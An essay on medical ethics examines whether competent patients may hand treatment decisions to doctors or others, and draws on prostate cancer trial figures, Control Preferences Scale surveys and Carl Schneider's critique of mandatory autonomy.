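# People who prefer others to decide for them, and whether self-determination can be waived

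## Deciding for oneself and handing a decision to someone else

Self-determination, or autonomy, means deciding the matters of one's own life by one's own judgement and values, and also the right to do so. Discussions of that right usually concern conflicts in which a person wants to decide and somebody else wants to stop them. But some people who have both the mental capacity and the right to decide would rather have a doctor, a spouse or an adult child decide for them. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether such people may hand the decision over, and how completely. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have studied the question longest.

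### A man of 68 with prostate cancer

A 68-year-old man with early-stage prostate cancer, for example, might have test results that put him in the second-lowest of the five risk groups that British doctors use. According to Prostate Cancer UK, doctors offer men in this group a choice of active surveillance (regular tests, with treatment held in reserve), surgery to remove the prostate, or radiotherapy. He would have less to choose between if his cancer were lower-risk, since *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes surveillance as the preferred first strategy for suitable men with confirmed low-risk disease.

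NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines for England, gives doctors a summary of a large British trial to use in this conversation. Some of its figures, per 100 men in each group, are these:

| Outcome | Surveillance | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not died of prostate cancer at 10 years | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Distant spread of the cancer at 10 years | 8 | 3 | 3 |
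| Moderate to severe urinary incontinence at 6 months | 4 | 19 | 6 |
| The same at 6 years | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Moderate or severe erection problems at 6 months | 29 | 66 | 48 |
| The same at 6 years | 40 | 50 | 36 |
| Bowel trouble with a moderate to severe effect on quality of life at 6 months | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| The same at 6 years | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Results were similar after longer follow-up. ProtecT, a British trial, randomised 1,643 men among the three options. After a median of 15 years, between 2% and 3% of each group had died of prostate cancer, while the cancer had spread in 9.4% of the monitored men and about 5% of the others. Rodríguez-Parras and colleagues warn against applying those figures directly to modern surveillance, because the trial relied mainly on blood tests and lacked today's MRI-based assessment.

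Better figures would help the man of 68, but they would not settle how much risk of incontinence is worth accepting to reduce the risk of spread from 8 in 100 to 3 in 100. A man who would lie awake over an untreated tumour and a man who would grieve for his sex life can read the same table and choose differently, and neither has made a mistake. The man of 68 understands this. He has read the table and asked sensible questions about it, and then he tells his urologist to decide.

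### Information, weighing and the final say

Those two words could mean several things. He might be giving up the *information*, which includes the diagnosis, the options and the numbers. He might be giving up the *weighing*, which is using that information to judge which option is best for him. Or he might be giving up the *final say* over which treatment goes ahead.

A patient can hand over some parts of a decision and keep others. The man in the example was still informed, because he had read the table before he spoke. Another patient might refuse to hear about incontinence but insist on approving whatever the urologist proposes. A patient can also leave all the weighing of options to the urologist and keep a veto.

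The weighing is the hardest to hand over cleanly, because it mixes estimates of what will happen with judgements of how much it matters. A urologist who calls the leakage "usually manageable" is already doing some of each. The law professor Carl Schneider, whose 1998 book *The Practice of Autonomy* attacked what he saw as an excessive reliance on patient choice, saw the appeal of leaving the estimates to doctors and the values to patients, but did not think anyone could separate the two at the bedside. Rothman (1999) agrees with him on this point in *Revisionism Misplaced*, a largely hostile review of the book.

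### Deference, delegation, waiver and alienation

Suppose the man asks the urologist what she would do in his place. She says surgery, and he answers, "Then I'll have surgery." This is *deference*. He adopts her judgement in place of his own but still makes the choice himself.

Suppose instead that he tells her to pick a treatment and let him know the date. He has now authorised her to decide in his place, which is *delegation*. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that authority essentially consists in transferring a decision from one person to another, and Owens starts from this idea in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* Delegation transfers the decision in this way, but deference does not. If she chooses surgery and he is dismayed, he has to undo a decision already made in his name. Had he deferred to her instead, he would not have agreed to anything until he said so.

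*Waiver* concerns the duties that other people owe the patient. The urologist has a duty to explain the treatment and a duty not to operate without his agreement. When he waives a right, he releases her from the duty on some occasion but keeps the right itself. "Skip the side effects, I don't want to hear them" is a waiver, and if he asks about them next week, she owes him an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* uses the term "waiveable waivers" for arrangements in which the patient can ask for information or control back at any time, and treats them as fairly easy to reconcile with autonomy. When he delegates the choice of treatment, he normally waives a right too, since he no longer requires her to get his agreement to the particular treatment she picks. He can also waive a right without delegating, as he does when he skips the side effects and then chooses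 for himself.

A patient who *alienates* his right to decide gives up the right itself and cannot take it back at will. For example, he might sign a contract under which the clinic chooses all his cancer treatment from then on, regardless of any later objection. If he said no on the morning of an operation, the surgeon could still go ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such contracts with selling oneself into slavery, which no one has the power to do, and suggests that a person may be equally unable to sign away the right to leave a clinical trial.

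A patient who lets his surgeon decide whether to remove his prostate waives his right to decide without alienating it, or giving it up permanently. The waiver can look like an alienation because he cannot take it back once he is under anaesthetic, and the prostate will not grow back. But when he wakes up, he has the same authority over his next treatment as he had over this one.

### Informed consent

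Doctors and courts deal with this mainly through *informed consent*, the permission a patient gives for a treatment after someone has explained its nature, risks and alternatives. Writers on medical ethics often break it into five elements, which Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements* lists as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. A *competent* person has the mental capacity to understand and make the decision in question, so someone may be competent to make a simple choice but not a complicated one. The man of 68 is competent to make this decision, and a doctor may not carry out a substantial intervention on him without his consent, even if it would do him good and every colleague recommends it.

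His "you decide" fits awkwardly into this scheme. The urologist needs permission for a particular treatment, and he has given her general permission for whichever one she prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually disapprove of such broad permission and urge patients to consent to each step as it comes.

For most of the history of medicine, nobody would have seen a problem with leaving decisions to the doctor. Ancient Hippocratic advice was to conceal most things from the patient. Under the older ethic Rothman describes, a physician decided alone, without a written record, whether a patient's pneumonia was "the old man's best friend" and should run its course. American courts recognised a need for consent to treatment in 1914, in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital*, and *Salgo v. Leland Stanford, Jr. University Board of Trustees* added a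 duty to inform in 1957. Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent* places the real shift after *Salgo*, in the second half of the century.

From the 1960s on, lawyers and philosophers began to weigh in on medical decisions. Hospitals set up ethics committees, regulators required signed forms, and patient autonomy became the guiding principle. An old man with pneumonia, for example, now made the decision about it himself. The change went further in the United States than elsewhere. As late as 1999, Rothman described angry European doctors who thought it criminal to ask a woman to choose between a radical mastectomy and a lumpectomy. By then Schneider was complaining that American bioethics had gone too far and turned a right into an obligation. He said, in terms he took from the philosopher Dan Brock, that it had made autonomy "mandatory" when it should be "optional".

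The reform settled who prevails when doctor and patient both want to decide, but it did less for cases where neither insists or the patient declines to decide. The usual tests of a valid choice don't help much here either. In *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, Rebecca Walker (2008) sets out the standard account, on which a choice is autonomous if a normal chooser makes it intentionally, with understanding and free of controlling influences. A patient who tells the doctor "You decide" can easily meet these conditions. Walker objects that the account checks the conditions around a choice without looking at whether the person is governing himself. She imagines a patient, William, who wants to do the exercises that will save his knee and believes he should, but never gets round to them. He understands everything and nobody is controlling him, yet he fails to govern himself. Likewise,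 a patient could validly hand over a decision without this settling whether he still governs his own life.

### Why one's own choice might matter

One reason to want a choice is that it brings better results. Scanlon's 1986 lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, begin with the example of a restaurant menu. He wants to enjoy his meal, and ordering for himself usually ensures that he does. This *instrumental* value of choice depends on his condition when he orders (he may be drunk, or eager to show off his French) and on what other ways of choosing are available. Among friends who know an exotic cuisine better than he does, he may eat better if one of them orders.

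The medical version of this reason is that patients know their own good better than doctors do and care about it more. Unlike the urologist, the man of 68 knows what sex means in his marriage. But he is frightened, he has known about the cancer for a few weeks, and he has never met anyone who lives with incontinence, whereas she has followed many men through all three options. If, after a long talk, she really is the better judge of which outcome will suit him, the instrumental reason favours leaving the choice to her, as Tom Walker points out in *Value of choice*. Raz's general defence of authority works in the same way. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and answers, in Owens's summary, that a person who lets someone else decide may be more likely to do what he ought to have done anyway. This raises no philosophical difficulty,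 only the factual question of who judges better, which may be hard to answer in a given clinic.

A problem arises if choosing matters even when it does not improve the result. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would choose better, because the present will then express his own feelings and thoughts about the occasion. He says the same of his furniture and, more strongly, of his career and how he lives. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a life belongs to the person living it, so that person must decide what to do with it "for better or worse" (quoted in Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*). Doctors already follow a similar principle when they accept a competent Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion, knowing that it may kill the patient.

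But the Jehovah's Witness wants to decide, so that example supports only a rule against taking decisions away from competent adults for the sake of a better outcome. It doesn't show whether they may hand decisions to someone else. If anything, the idea of ownership suggests that they may, since owners can usually transfer what they own. Arneson adds that on Feinberg's conception a person may waive or transfer almost all of his autonomy rights.

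Handing over a decision also preserves some of the value that choice has apart from its results. Scanlon notes that being denied a choice can mark a person as falling below the expected standard of competence. Tom Walker applies this to the clinic, where denying a patient a choice can convey that the staff do not see him as a competent equal. A genuine opportunity to choose protects the patient from that insult. The man of 68 has had that opportunity and turned it down, so nobody has demeaned him. A person can also have reasons apart from the results for *not* choosing. Scanlon would rather not be the one who decides whether his friend or a stranger gets a job, and a patient might reasonably prefer not to be the person who chose the operation that left him incontinent.

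The idea that people make their lives their own by choosing does count against handing a decision to someone else. If choice matters for that reason, being offered a choice is not enough, because the value lies in making it. Tom Walker, who does not think any single account of choice captures everything, concludes that on this view doctors should not choose for competent patients who ask them to, and should insist that the patients choose for themselves. Neither the urologist's better judgement nor the man's own wish would then be a reason for the urologist to decide.

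The question is whether the value of deciding for oneself binds someone who does not want to. The answer may also depend on whom he asks. His daughter has known him all her life, but she knows little about radiotherapy and has her own stake in how long he lives. An AI system has no such stake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy already discusses a future in which language models reliably predict which treatments patients like him will be glad to have had. If such a system judged better than the man, the urologist and the daughter, the instrumental reason would favour asking it, and any objection to his telling it "you decide" would have to rest on something other than the result.

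## How many people want others to decide, and what they mean by it

In February 2026, researchers in Zurich reported that 77% of their dental patients wanted the dentist to make the final decision about treatment. Three months later, researchers in Berlin reported that only 8% of their kidney transplant patients wanted the doctor to make it. Both teams used the same questionnaire, and older surveys have produced figures across that range. Much of the spread comes from how researchers word the question and which decision patients have in mind. Very few of the people who would leave the decision to the doctor want to be excluded from the process.

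### Surveys in which most patients leave it to the doctor

The simplest method is to give patients a sentence and ask whether they agree with it. *Patient Preferences for Medical Decision Making* (Arora and McHorney, 2000) used the sentence "I prefer to leave decisions about my medical care up to my doctor." The patients had high blood pressure, diabetes, heart disease or depression, and had joined a large American study in the late 1980s. Excluding those who answered "uncertain", 69% of 2,197 patients agreed. Including them, 61.6% of 2,472 agreed, and only 17.1% agreed strongly.

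Researchers at the University of Chicago Medical Center later put the same sentence to general medical inpatients for most of a decade. Tak, Ruhnke and Meltzer's 2013 paper, discussed in The Incidental Economist's *Is this a study of shared decision making?*, covers answers from 21,754 patients. Of these, 71.1% preferred to leave decisions to the doctor, although 96.3% wanted information about their illness and their options. Patients who preferred to take part stayed in hospital 0.26 days longer than those with a strong wish to delegate, and their care cost $865 more, compared with averages of 5.34 days and $14,576. These differences do not show that taking part in decisions lengthens a hospital stay. As The Incidental Economist points out, the researchers asked one question at admission, assigned nobody at random, and did not know whether the patients who wanted a say got one.

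*Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction* (Ruhnke, Tak and Meltzer, 2020) covers 13,902 admissions to the same hospital. In that study, 37.7% of patients definitely agreed with the sentence and 33.3% somewhat agreed, so nearly half of the 71% gave the weaker answer. *Predictors of hospitalised patients' preferences for physician-directed medical decision-making* covers 8,308 inpatients there, of whom 67% preferred to leave decisions to the doctor, but 97% wanted doctors to offer them choices and consider their opinions, so at least 64% wanted both. All three papers draw on general medical patients at one hospital, so their results are closer to one finding than three.

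The same combination appeared outside hospitals, in 2002 interviews with a representative sample of 2,765 English-speaking American adults. Of these, 52% preferred to leave the final decision to their doctor, and 44% preferred to rely on the doctor for medical knowledge rather than look for it themselves. Yet 96% wanted their doctor to offer them choices and ask for their opinion.

Healthy people may also misjudge what they would want when ill. In 1992 the Canadian researchers Lesley Degner and Jeffrey Sloan compared 436 people newly diagnosed with cancer with 482 members of the public. Of the patients, 59% wanted their doctors to make the treatment decisions, while 64% of the members of the public surveyed thought they would want to choose for themselves if they got cancer. The two groups were different people, so the comparison can't show that a diagnosis changes anyone's mind, but it is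 a reason not to rely on what healthy people predict.

### The Control Preferences Scale

Degner also developed the Control Preferences Scale, the questionnaire that the Zurich and Berlin teams used. It has five statements, often printed on cards, each describing a different division of labour between patient and doctor. The researcher shows the statements or reads them out, and the patient picks the one closest to what he wants. Researchers usually group the answers as active (cards A and B), collaborative (C) or passive (D and E). Some ask again after the decision which card describes what actually happened.

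Three studies give results for every card. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) asked kidney transplant patients with poor kidney function which role they wanted in choosing a treatment, such as dialysis, if the transplant failed. *Patients' Preferences for Participation in Treatment Decision-Making at the End of Life* (Brom, Pasman and colleagues, 2014) asked people in Amsterdam with incurable brain or bowel cancer. *Patients' preferences regarding shared decision-making in prosthodontic treatment* (Strauss, Moser and colleagues, 2026) asked people having teeth replaced or restored at a university clinic.

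| Card | Kidney transplant, Berlin (71 patients) | Incurable cancer, Amsterdam (28) | Dental work, Zurich (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the patient makes the final decision | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| B: the patient makes it after seriously considering the doctor's opinion | 39% | 32% | 2% |
| C: patient and doctor share responsibility | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| D: the doctor makes it but seriously considers the patient's opinion | 8% | 21% | 61% |
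| E: the patient leaves all decisions to the doctor | 0% | 7% | 16% |

One of the Amsterdam patients could not settle on a card. The table also shows how much information is lost when D and E are merged as "passive". A patient who picks D still expects the doctor to take his opinion seriously. Nobody in Berlin picked E, so all six "passive" patients there wanted their opinions taken seriously.

### Why the figures differ

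Some of the gap between surveys comes from wording. *Patients' Preference for Participation in Medical Decision-Making* (Becker, Gross and colleagues, 2022) used the scale with 761 medical inpatients at three Swiss teaching hospitals and classed 22% as passive, 62% as collaborative and 15% as active. The Chicago patients were also medical inpatients, but they had no way to ask for a shared decision because they could only agree or disagree, more or less firmly, with leaving decisions to the doctor.

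For 71% of the Swiss patients to agree with the Chicago sentence, nearly four-fifths of the collaborative group would have had to agree. That is possible, but it is a lot to expect from a change of wording. The Berlin figures are even harder to reconcile with Chicago's. If everyone who chose card C had agreed with the Chicago sentence, the total would still have been only 52%. To reach 71%, about half of those who chose card B would have had to agree too. A proper test of whether wording explains the difference would ask the same patients both questions.

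The Zurich result cannot be due to the scale, since Becker and colleagues used the same one in the same country and found less than a third as many passive patients. The kind of decision is a more likely explanation. A patient may have views about how his teeth look, but he probably has none about how to anchor a bridge. The number itself may also be unreliable, because Strauss and colleagues recruited whoever was available at the clinic, and three-quarters of their 64 patients were men. Patients also had so much trouble understanding the statements that the researchers changed their plan and had each patient answer only once. In those answers, 26.5% said they had played the most active role in their treatment, though only one patient had wanted that role. Strauss and colleagues suggest that patients became more involved as treatment went on, but confusion about the statements would explain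 the answers just as well.

Differences between the patients also matter, though not consistently across studies. In Arora and McHorney's data, the odds of wanting an active role were about seven times as high among patients aged 35 to 44 as among those aged 75 or over, and three and a half times as high among college graduates as among people who had not finished school. But age cannot explain why 69% of their patients and 71% of Chicago's were passive compared with 8% of Berlin's, because the average age in all three samples was about 57. Education might explain part of the gap, since about 42% of the Berlin patients had a university degree or similar qualification, against 19% in the Chicago sample that Ruhnke and colleagues describe. However, Becker and colleagues found no significant link with either age or education among their Swiss inpatients. American surveys also find differences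 between ethnic groups.

The Berlin patients were also choosing something that would shape their daily lives, and many had been patients for years. They had volunteered for a trial, which people with little interest in their treatment may be less inclined to do.

Contrary to their expectation, Arora and McHorney found that the patients who valued their health most were the least likely to want an active role in decisions. One explanation they offer is that such patients believe experts get the best results. If so, these patients have an instrumental reason for handing over the decision, since they care how it turns out and think an expert is the better judge.

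Patients may also have come to want more involvement over time. *Patient preferences for shared decisions* (2011), a review of 115 studies, reports that most patients preferred to share decisions in 63% of the studies. That proportion rose from 50% of studies before 2000 to 71% of later ones. Part of the rise may simply reflect a move towards questionnaires that offer sharing as an answer, since the review also reports that the choice of measure affected the answers. When researchers in both periods asked patients whether they preferred to leave medical decisions to their doctor, 69% of Arora and McHorney's patients agreed in the late 1980s, and 71% of the Chicago inpatients agreed in the 2000s. Those samples are too different to rule out a real change.

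### Solving a problem and choosing among outcomes

Some of what patients hand over is work they don't think they can do. Kraetschmer, Irvine and Deber (1996), in *What Role Do Patients Wish to Play in Treatment Decision Making?*, distinguish *problem solving*, finding the one right answer, from *decision making*, choosing the set of outcomes one most wants. For the 68-year-old with prostate cancer, working out how likely the cancer is to spread is problem solving, while choosing how much incontinence to risk to make that less likely is decision making.

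Kraetschmer and colleagues surveyed 300 patients who were having an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels, at a Toronto hospital. The patients rated who should do the problem solving and who should make the decisions, on a scale from 1 (the doctor only) to 5 (the patient only). For problem solving, 98.4% of the scores fell between 1 and 3, while for decision making 78% fell between 3 and 5. The researchers conclude that patients want doctors to solve the problems but that few want to give up control of the decisions.

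This conclusion is a little too neat, because a score of 3 falls in both ranges, so a patient who wanted to share everything equally would have supported both halves of it. The researchers had also already separated the tasks that patients rated, and Schneider doubted that anyone could separate them at the bedside. Still, the result shows that people who leave the medical reasoning to a doctor often want at least an equal part in choosing the outcome. The patients were more willing to give up control when the imagined case was chest pain that might kill them than when it was a urinary or fertility problem.

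Flynn, Smith and Vanness (2006), in *A typology of preferences for participation in healthcare decision making*, think it misleading to call patients active or passive, since people want different things from different parts of the process. In a postal survey of older people in Wisconsin, they measured preferences for several of these parts separately. Their typology distinguishes information, deliberation (roughly, weighing the options) and control (roughly, having the final say). Someone who wants to hear every option but not discuss them, and would leave the choice to the doctor, fits a clear type in this typology. On the Control Preferences Scale, he would look much the same as someone who did not want to hear the options.

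### What patients say they mean

Interviews make it easier to see what people intend to give up. For *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health‐care decision making* (2016), Zizzo, Bell and colleagues surveyed 65 people with early Parkinson's disease at a specialist clinic and interviewed 20 of them. On scales from 0 to 100, the 65 averaged 88 for wanting information and 63 for wanting to take part in decisions. Everyone interviewed wanted to hear about the treatment options and join in the discussion, but they differed over who should make the final decision.

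Those who preferred to leave the decision to the doctor said they would still have to consent. One was happy for the doctor to decide but added, "it's certain that it will be with my consent", and expected that an unwanted treatment would not go ahead. This patient would let the doctor weigh the options but keep a veto. The patients thought a doctor could properly exclude someone from a decision altogether only if that person lacked mental capacity.

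Some patients left drug doses to the neurologist but kept decisions about how to live, such as whether to move house. One patient wanted the doctor to decide about medication but thought patients should decide for themselves whether to have chemotherapy at all. Another was too frightened to hear anything about the disease and wanted a spouse to receive all the information instead, but still did not want anyone to hide something important.

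These were well-educated people at a clinic that practises patient-centred care, so others may be more willing to give up control. They also showed more deference to doctors in the questionnaire than in the interviews. About a third of the 65 agreed that patients should go along with a doctor's advice even when they disagree with it.

The Amsterdam interviews show that the cards can match people's views only loosely. Almost all of Brom and colleagues' patients found it hard to pick one. A tiler with bowel cancer chose card B, which made him an active patient, because he thought it wrong to dump the decision on a doctor. But he meant to defer to the doctor's advice, though without delegating the decision, and explained, "He's the cancer specialist, I'm a tiler." A woman with the same disease chose card D because she had no medical training and did not see what say she could have in cancer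 treatment. She and the tiler might have very similar conversations with their doctors and end up with the same treatment, yet a survey would put them in opposite groups.

### How stable the preference is

Osmanodja and colleagues asked their Berlin patients again over the course of a year and found no significant change in preferences from visit to visit. Six of 71 patients were passive at the start, and four of 58 were passive at their most recent follow-up visit. Totals like these can stay the same while individual patients' preferences change in opposite directions, so they are better evidence about the group than about any one patient.

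There is little other evidence on whether these preferences are stable. Arora and McHorney asked their patients only once. *Congruence between patients’ preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making* reviews 44 papers that compare the role patients wanted with the role they had. Researchers asked about the preference beforehand in only 12 of them and afterwards in the other 32, when patients may already have adjusted their answers to what had happened. *Patients' preference for involvement in medical decision making*, a review of what influences these preferences, concludes that they probably develop with experience and may change with the stage of an illness.

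Patients disagree about the direction of that change. Several in Amsterdam expected to take more control later, once living longer became less realistic and the quality of their remaining time mattered more. One man imagined starting at card D, moving to C and finally making a decision himself, as on card B. Among Zizzo and colleagues' Parkinson's patients, 57% agreed that they would want the doctor to take more control as their illness worsened. But when the same patients read short descriptions of particular situations, they wanted more say over advancing symptoms than over routine care, and the most say over emotional distress.

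Deber's distinction may explain some of this. An oncologist can judge which drug is most likely to prolong life, but it is for the patient to judge whether three more months are worth the nausea. A patient could let the oncologist choose the first drug and insist on deciding about the last one himself, without having changed his mind about who should decide what. The Parkinson's patients may also have been thinking of dementia, which can come late in the disease and would leave them unable to decide.

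Preferences seem to vary less when the decisions are similar. In *Patient participation in decisions about disease modifying anti-rheumatic drugs*, a survey of people with rheumatic disease, the share who wanted the doctor to decide ranged from 25% to 32% across decisions about starting each of three kinds of drug and about cutting down. For starting a standard drug, 32% of all respondents wanted the doctor to decide, but 72% of those who had faced that decision said the doctor had made it. Counting patients whose doctors decide for them would therefore greatly overstate how many want this.

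### Decisions for a time when the patient cannot decide

People are much more willing to let others decide for them once they can no longer decide for themselves. *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions* (Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues, 2000) used data from two American studies of hospital patients: HELP, which covered older people, and SUPPORT, which covered the seriously ill. The patients had already said whether they would want resuscitation. Researchers also asked them whether, if they became unable to decide, the hospital should follow that stated wish or let their family and doctor decide.

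In HELP, 363 of 513 patients (70.8%) chose to have the family and doctor decide, and in SUPPORT 504 of 646 (78.0%) did. *Deferred decision making* (Kim and Kjervik, 2005) reports a similar 77% among 362 seriously ill patients in pain, but its data also came from SUPPORT.

This result is striking because these patients were willing to let others override a wish they had stated. It doesn't show that they would hand over decisions they could still make themselves. An unconscious patient can't decide, so letting someone else do it gives up no control he could have used at the time. He may also expect his family to start from what he said and depart from it only if something happens that he did not foresee. The question did not distinguish that expectation from a wish to give the family full discretion. It also grouped family and doctor together, so the answers don't show which of them patients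 trusted. Patients who did not want resuscitation were more likely to leave the decision to others, although one might have expected them to insist on their refusal.

### Being left out and wanting a recommendation

Few competent patients want to be left out of decisions. In Chicago, at most 3% did not want doctors to offer them choices and consider their opinions, and in the 2002 national survey the figure was 4%. Nobody chose card E in Berlin, but two people did in Amsterdam and ten in Zurich, where the answers are least reliable. Even card E does not mention consent, so people who choose it may assume, like the Parkinson's patients, that no treatment will go ahead without their agreement. The cards also don't mention whether patients could later take a decision back, so the figures don't show how many would waive the right to decide and how many would give it up permanently.

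Many more want the doctor to make the final decision after listening to them. A single percentage would be misleading, since the share who chose card D ranged from 8% in Berlin to 61% in Zurich. The Chicago figure of 71% probably includes many of these people, as well as others who would have asked for a shared decision given the chance.

None of these surveys directly measured how many patients want a recommendation. The closest measure is how many chose card B, C or D, which all give both the patient and the doctor a part in the decision. These cards were chosen by 65 of 71 patients in Berlin (92%), 25 of 28 in Amsterdam (89%) and 53 of 64 in Zurich (83%). Any three of the five cards would probably cover many patients, and a doctor can give an opinion without making a recommendation. But although the Berlin and Zurich patients differed widely over who should have the final say, similar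 proportions wanted the doctor's view to count alongside their own.

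## The view that patients may leave decisions to others

Carl Schneider read many of the older surveys and memoirs of illness and concluded that bioethicists had misjudged what patients want. In *The Life of the Sick Person*, an excerpt from *The Practice of Autonomy*, Schneider (1998) says he thinks the usual defence of patient choice rests on the reasoning that people want to make all the decisions that shape their lives, that few decisions shape a life more than medical ones, and that patients therefore want to make their own medical decisions.

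Schneider rejects the first premise. He argues that even healthy people regularly let others decide when a decision takes too much time or effort, or bores them. In the earlier *Bioethics with a Human Face* (1994), he called the mistake of assuming otherwise "hyper-rationalism". He meant working out how people must behave instead of observing how they do, and picturing them as dispassionate deliberators who want as much control as they can get.

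### Why a sick person might not want to decide

Schneider argues that some patients leave decisions to others because they expect someone else to judge better than they would. His other reasons have more to do with being ill, and he illustrates them with examples from patients' memoirs.

Illness uses up strength. After a stroke, the choreographer Agnes de Mille found that every small act had become a test of skill. She was glad of her doctors' expertise but resisted their explanations because she wanted to save her energy for surviving. She wrote that the dreadful possibilities "were entirely the doctors' business."

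Responsibility for a bad outcome is also painful. Robert Murphy, an anthropologist dying of a spinal tumour, saw some good in making patients responsible for their own recovery. But he noticed that if effort can bring improvement, a patient who gets no better may look as though he isn't trying. Schneider adds that this burden can distort the decision. In a study of kidney donation he cites, potential donors tended to see giving a kidney as inevitable and to describe it as "no decision at all".

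Finally, deciding well requires studying the disease, which some patients find dull and others find frightening. Reynolds Price, a writer with cancer of the spinal cord, chose never to open his medical file. He explained that he had tried all his life to live up to other people's hopes, so if someone predicted his death, he was "liable to oblige."

These memoirs make the reluctance easy to understand, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, since few patients publish books. They also describe people giving up different things. Price refused information, while de Mille refused both the information and the work of weighing it. Murphy complained about blame, and in the passage Schneider quotes he does not ask anyone to decide for him. Schneider told the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, that he had once hoped to use memoirs like these to write a book about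 how patients make decisions, but gave up because the writers almost never described making a decision (Schneider 2004, *Aging and Care-Giving*).

### Whether informed consent prepares patients to decide

In the later *After Autonomy*, Schneider (2006) argues a different point, that informed consent doesn't equip patients to decide even when they want to. For it to work, doctors have to give patients the information, patients have to understand and remember it, and they have to reason well from it. He thinks the evidence is discouraging at all three steps.

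His evidence on disclosure is a 1999 study of conversations between doctors and patients by Clarence Braddock and colleagues. They looked for seven things: the patient's role in the decision, what the decision was about, the alternatives, the pros and cons, the uncertainties, a check of the patient's understanding, and a discussion of the patient's preference. Only 9.0% of decisions met their criteria for completeness, including 17.2% of basic decisions, no intermediate ones and 0.5% of complex ones (a single decision). Doctors said more when the decision was complex, but even then they discussed alternatives only 29.5% of the time and pros and cons 26.3%.

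Schneider told the Council that patients had received the information they needed in only 9% of cases. This overstates the finding a little, because the criteria covered more than information. A doctor could have explained everything and still not met them by failing to check that the patient understood. Even so, the figures for discussing alternatives and pros and cons are bad.

*Assessment of Shared Decision-making for Stroke Prevention in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, a randomised trial from 2020, also found that clinicians did little to involve patients, in this case in decisions about drugs to prevent blood clots. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score for involving patients was 29.1 with ordinary care and only slightly higher, at 33.0, when clinicians used a tool designed to help. Braddock used a different scale, so the results can't be compared directly to see whether practice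 has improved since 1999.

Schneider describes a study by David Herz and colleagues that tested how well 106 patients facing routine spinal surgery understood what they had been told. A surgeon explained the operation with printed materials and models, and then a nurse taught a class on the same topics. Right after the class, patients answered 53.1% of multiple-choice questions and 34% of open-ended questions correctly. On the risks of surgery, they scored 50% on multiple-choice questions and 22.8% on open-ended ones.

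Patients seem to do better when researchers ask what they remember from an ordinary appointment. In *Factors associated with patient recall of key information in ambulatory specialty care*, patients accurately recalled about 85% of items, although less educated patients recalled fewer. Remembering what a doctor said is easier than answering questions about anatomy and risk, so both results can be right. Schneider's best evidence on this step may be a survey of women with breast cancer that he described to the Council. Only 40% of those who said they cared most about survival knew how the survival rates of their treatments compared, after consulting an average of 5.5 sources.

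Schneider's evidence on reasoning comes partly from watching patients choose. He offers what he admits is a caricature of how people with failing kidneys choose between two kinds of dialysis. Some hear that the first kind involves two large needles and immediately ask for the other. Others hear about the needles calmly, learn that the second kind involves a tube that would show in a bathing suit, and choose the first. The patients he watched never asked which method people survive longer on. He also helped to interview men in Ann Arbor, for up to an hour and a half each, about whether to have a blood test for prostate cancer. One reason the men gave for wanting the test was that prevention is better than cure, although the test does not prevent cancer.

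Patients who enjoy the research may not decide any differently. William Martin, a sociologist with prostate cancer, became so absorbed in the literature that he sometimes almost forgot why he was reading it. When he had to choose a treatment, he found that he had already decided during a conversation with his surgeon, without noticing or knowing why.

Schneider adds that people are bad at predicting their own feelings. They usually overestimate how strongly a future event will affect them and for how long. The man of 68 with prostate cancer, for example, might expect incontinence to ruin his life when he would largely get used to it.

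These problems give a patient good reason to want help, but they don't show that a doctor who takes over will choose better. Doctors are themselves responsible for the failure to disclose. Braddock and colleagues found that doctors asked about patients' preferences in at most 27.2% of decisions, and a doctor who hasn't asked what a patient cares about doesn't know enough to choose for him. Poor reasoning is also just as common among patients who insist on deciding. If it were enough to justify letting doctors decide, it would also justify overruling those patients, which goes well beyond allowing people to leave decisions to others when they want to.

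### Optional and mandatory autonomy

Schneider was borrowing from Dan Brock when he complained that bioethicists had made autonomy mandatory. Brock distinguished an *optional* model of the patient's role, in which a patient is entitled but not required to take an active part in medical decisions, from a *mandatory* model, in which he is required to take part.

Rothman answered that he knew of nobody who defended mandatory autonomy. Brock had described it as a theoretical position and had not attributed it to any real bioethicist. Schneider himself counted Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote the field's best-known textbook, as supporters of the optional model. Rothman thought that only one writer, Jay Katz of Yale Law School, had sometimes exaggerated the need for patients to decide, and that Katz did not amount to a movement. Schneider had also offered one patient as an example of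 mandatory autonomy, but Rothman thought the man had received excellent medical care, because his doctor had shared the research with him and left him feeling like a full partner in every decision.

Beauchamp and Childress have also replied to Schneider. In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook, they write that the duty to respect autonomy gives patients a right, but not a duty, to choose. They add that a patient's decision to delegate can itself be autonomous, and that forcing choices or information on people is usually wrong.

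Schneider's treatment of Brock also supports Rothman's complaint. In 1994 and 2006 he quoted Brock as a moderate spokesman for the standard view that the doctor supplies the facts and the patient the values. Yet Brock (1993), in *The ideal of shared decision making between physicians and patients*, accepts this division only as a rough guide to practice and calls it "too simplistic" as an ideal. By 2006 Schneider conceded that the strongest form of mandatory autonomy had "relatively few avowed proponents", though he thought milder versions were spreading among bioethicists, doctors, patients and his own medical students.

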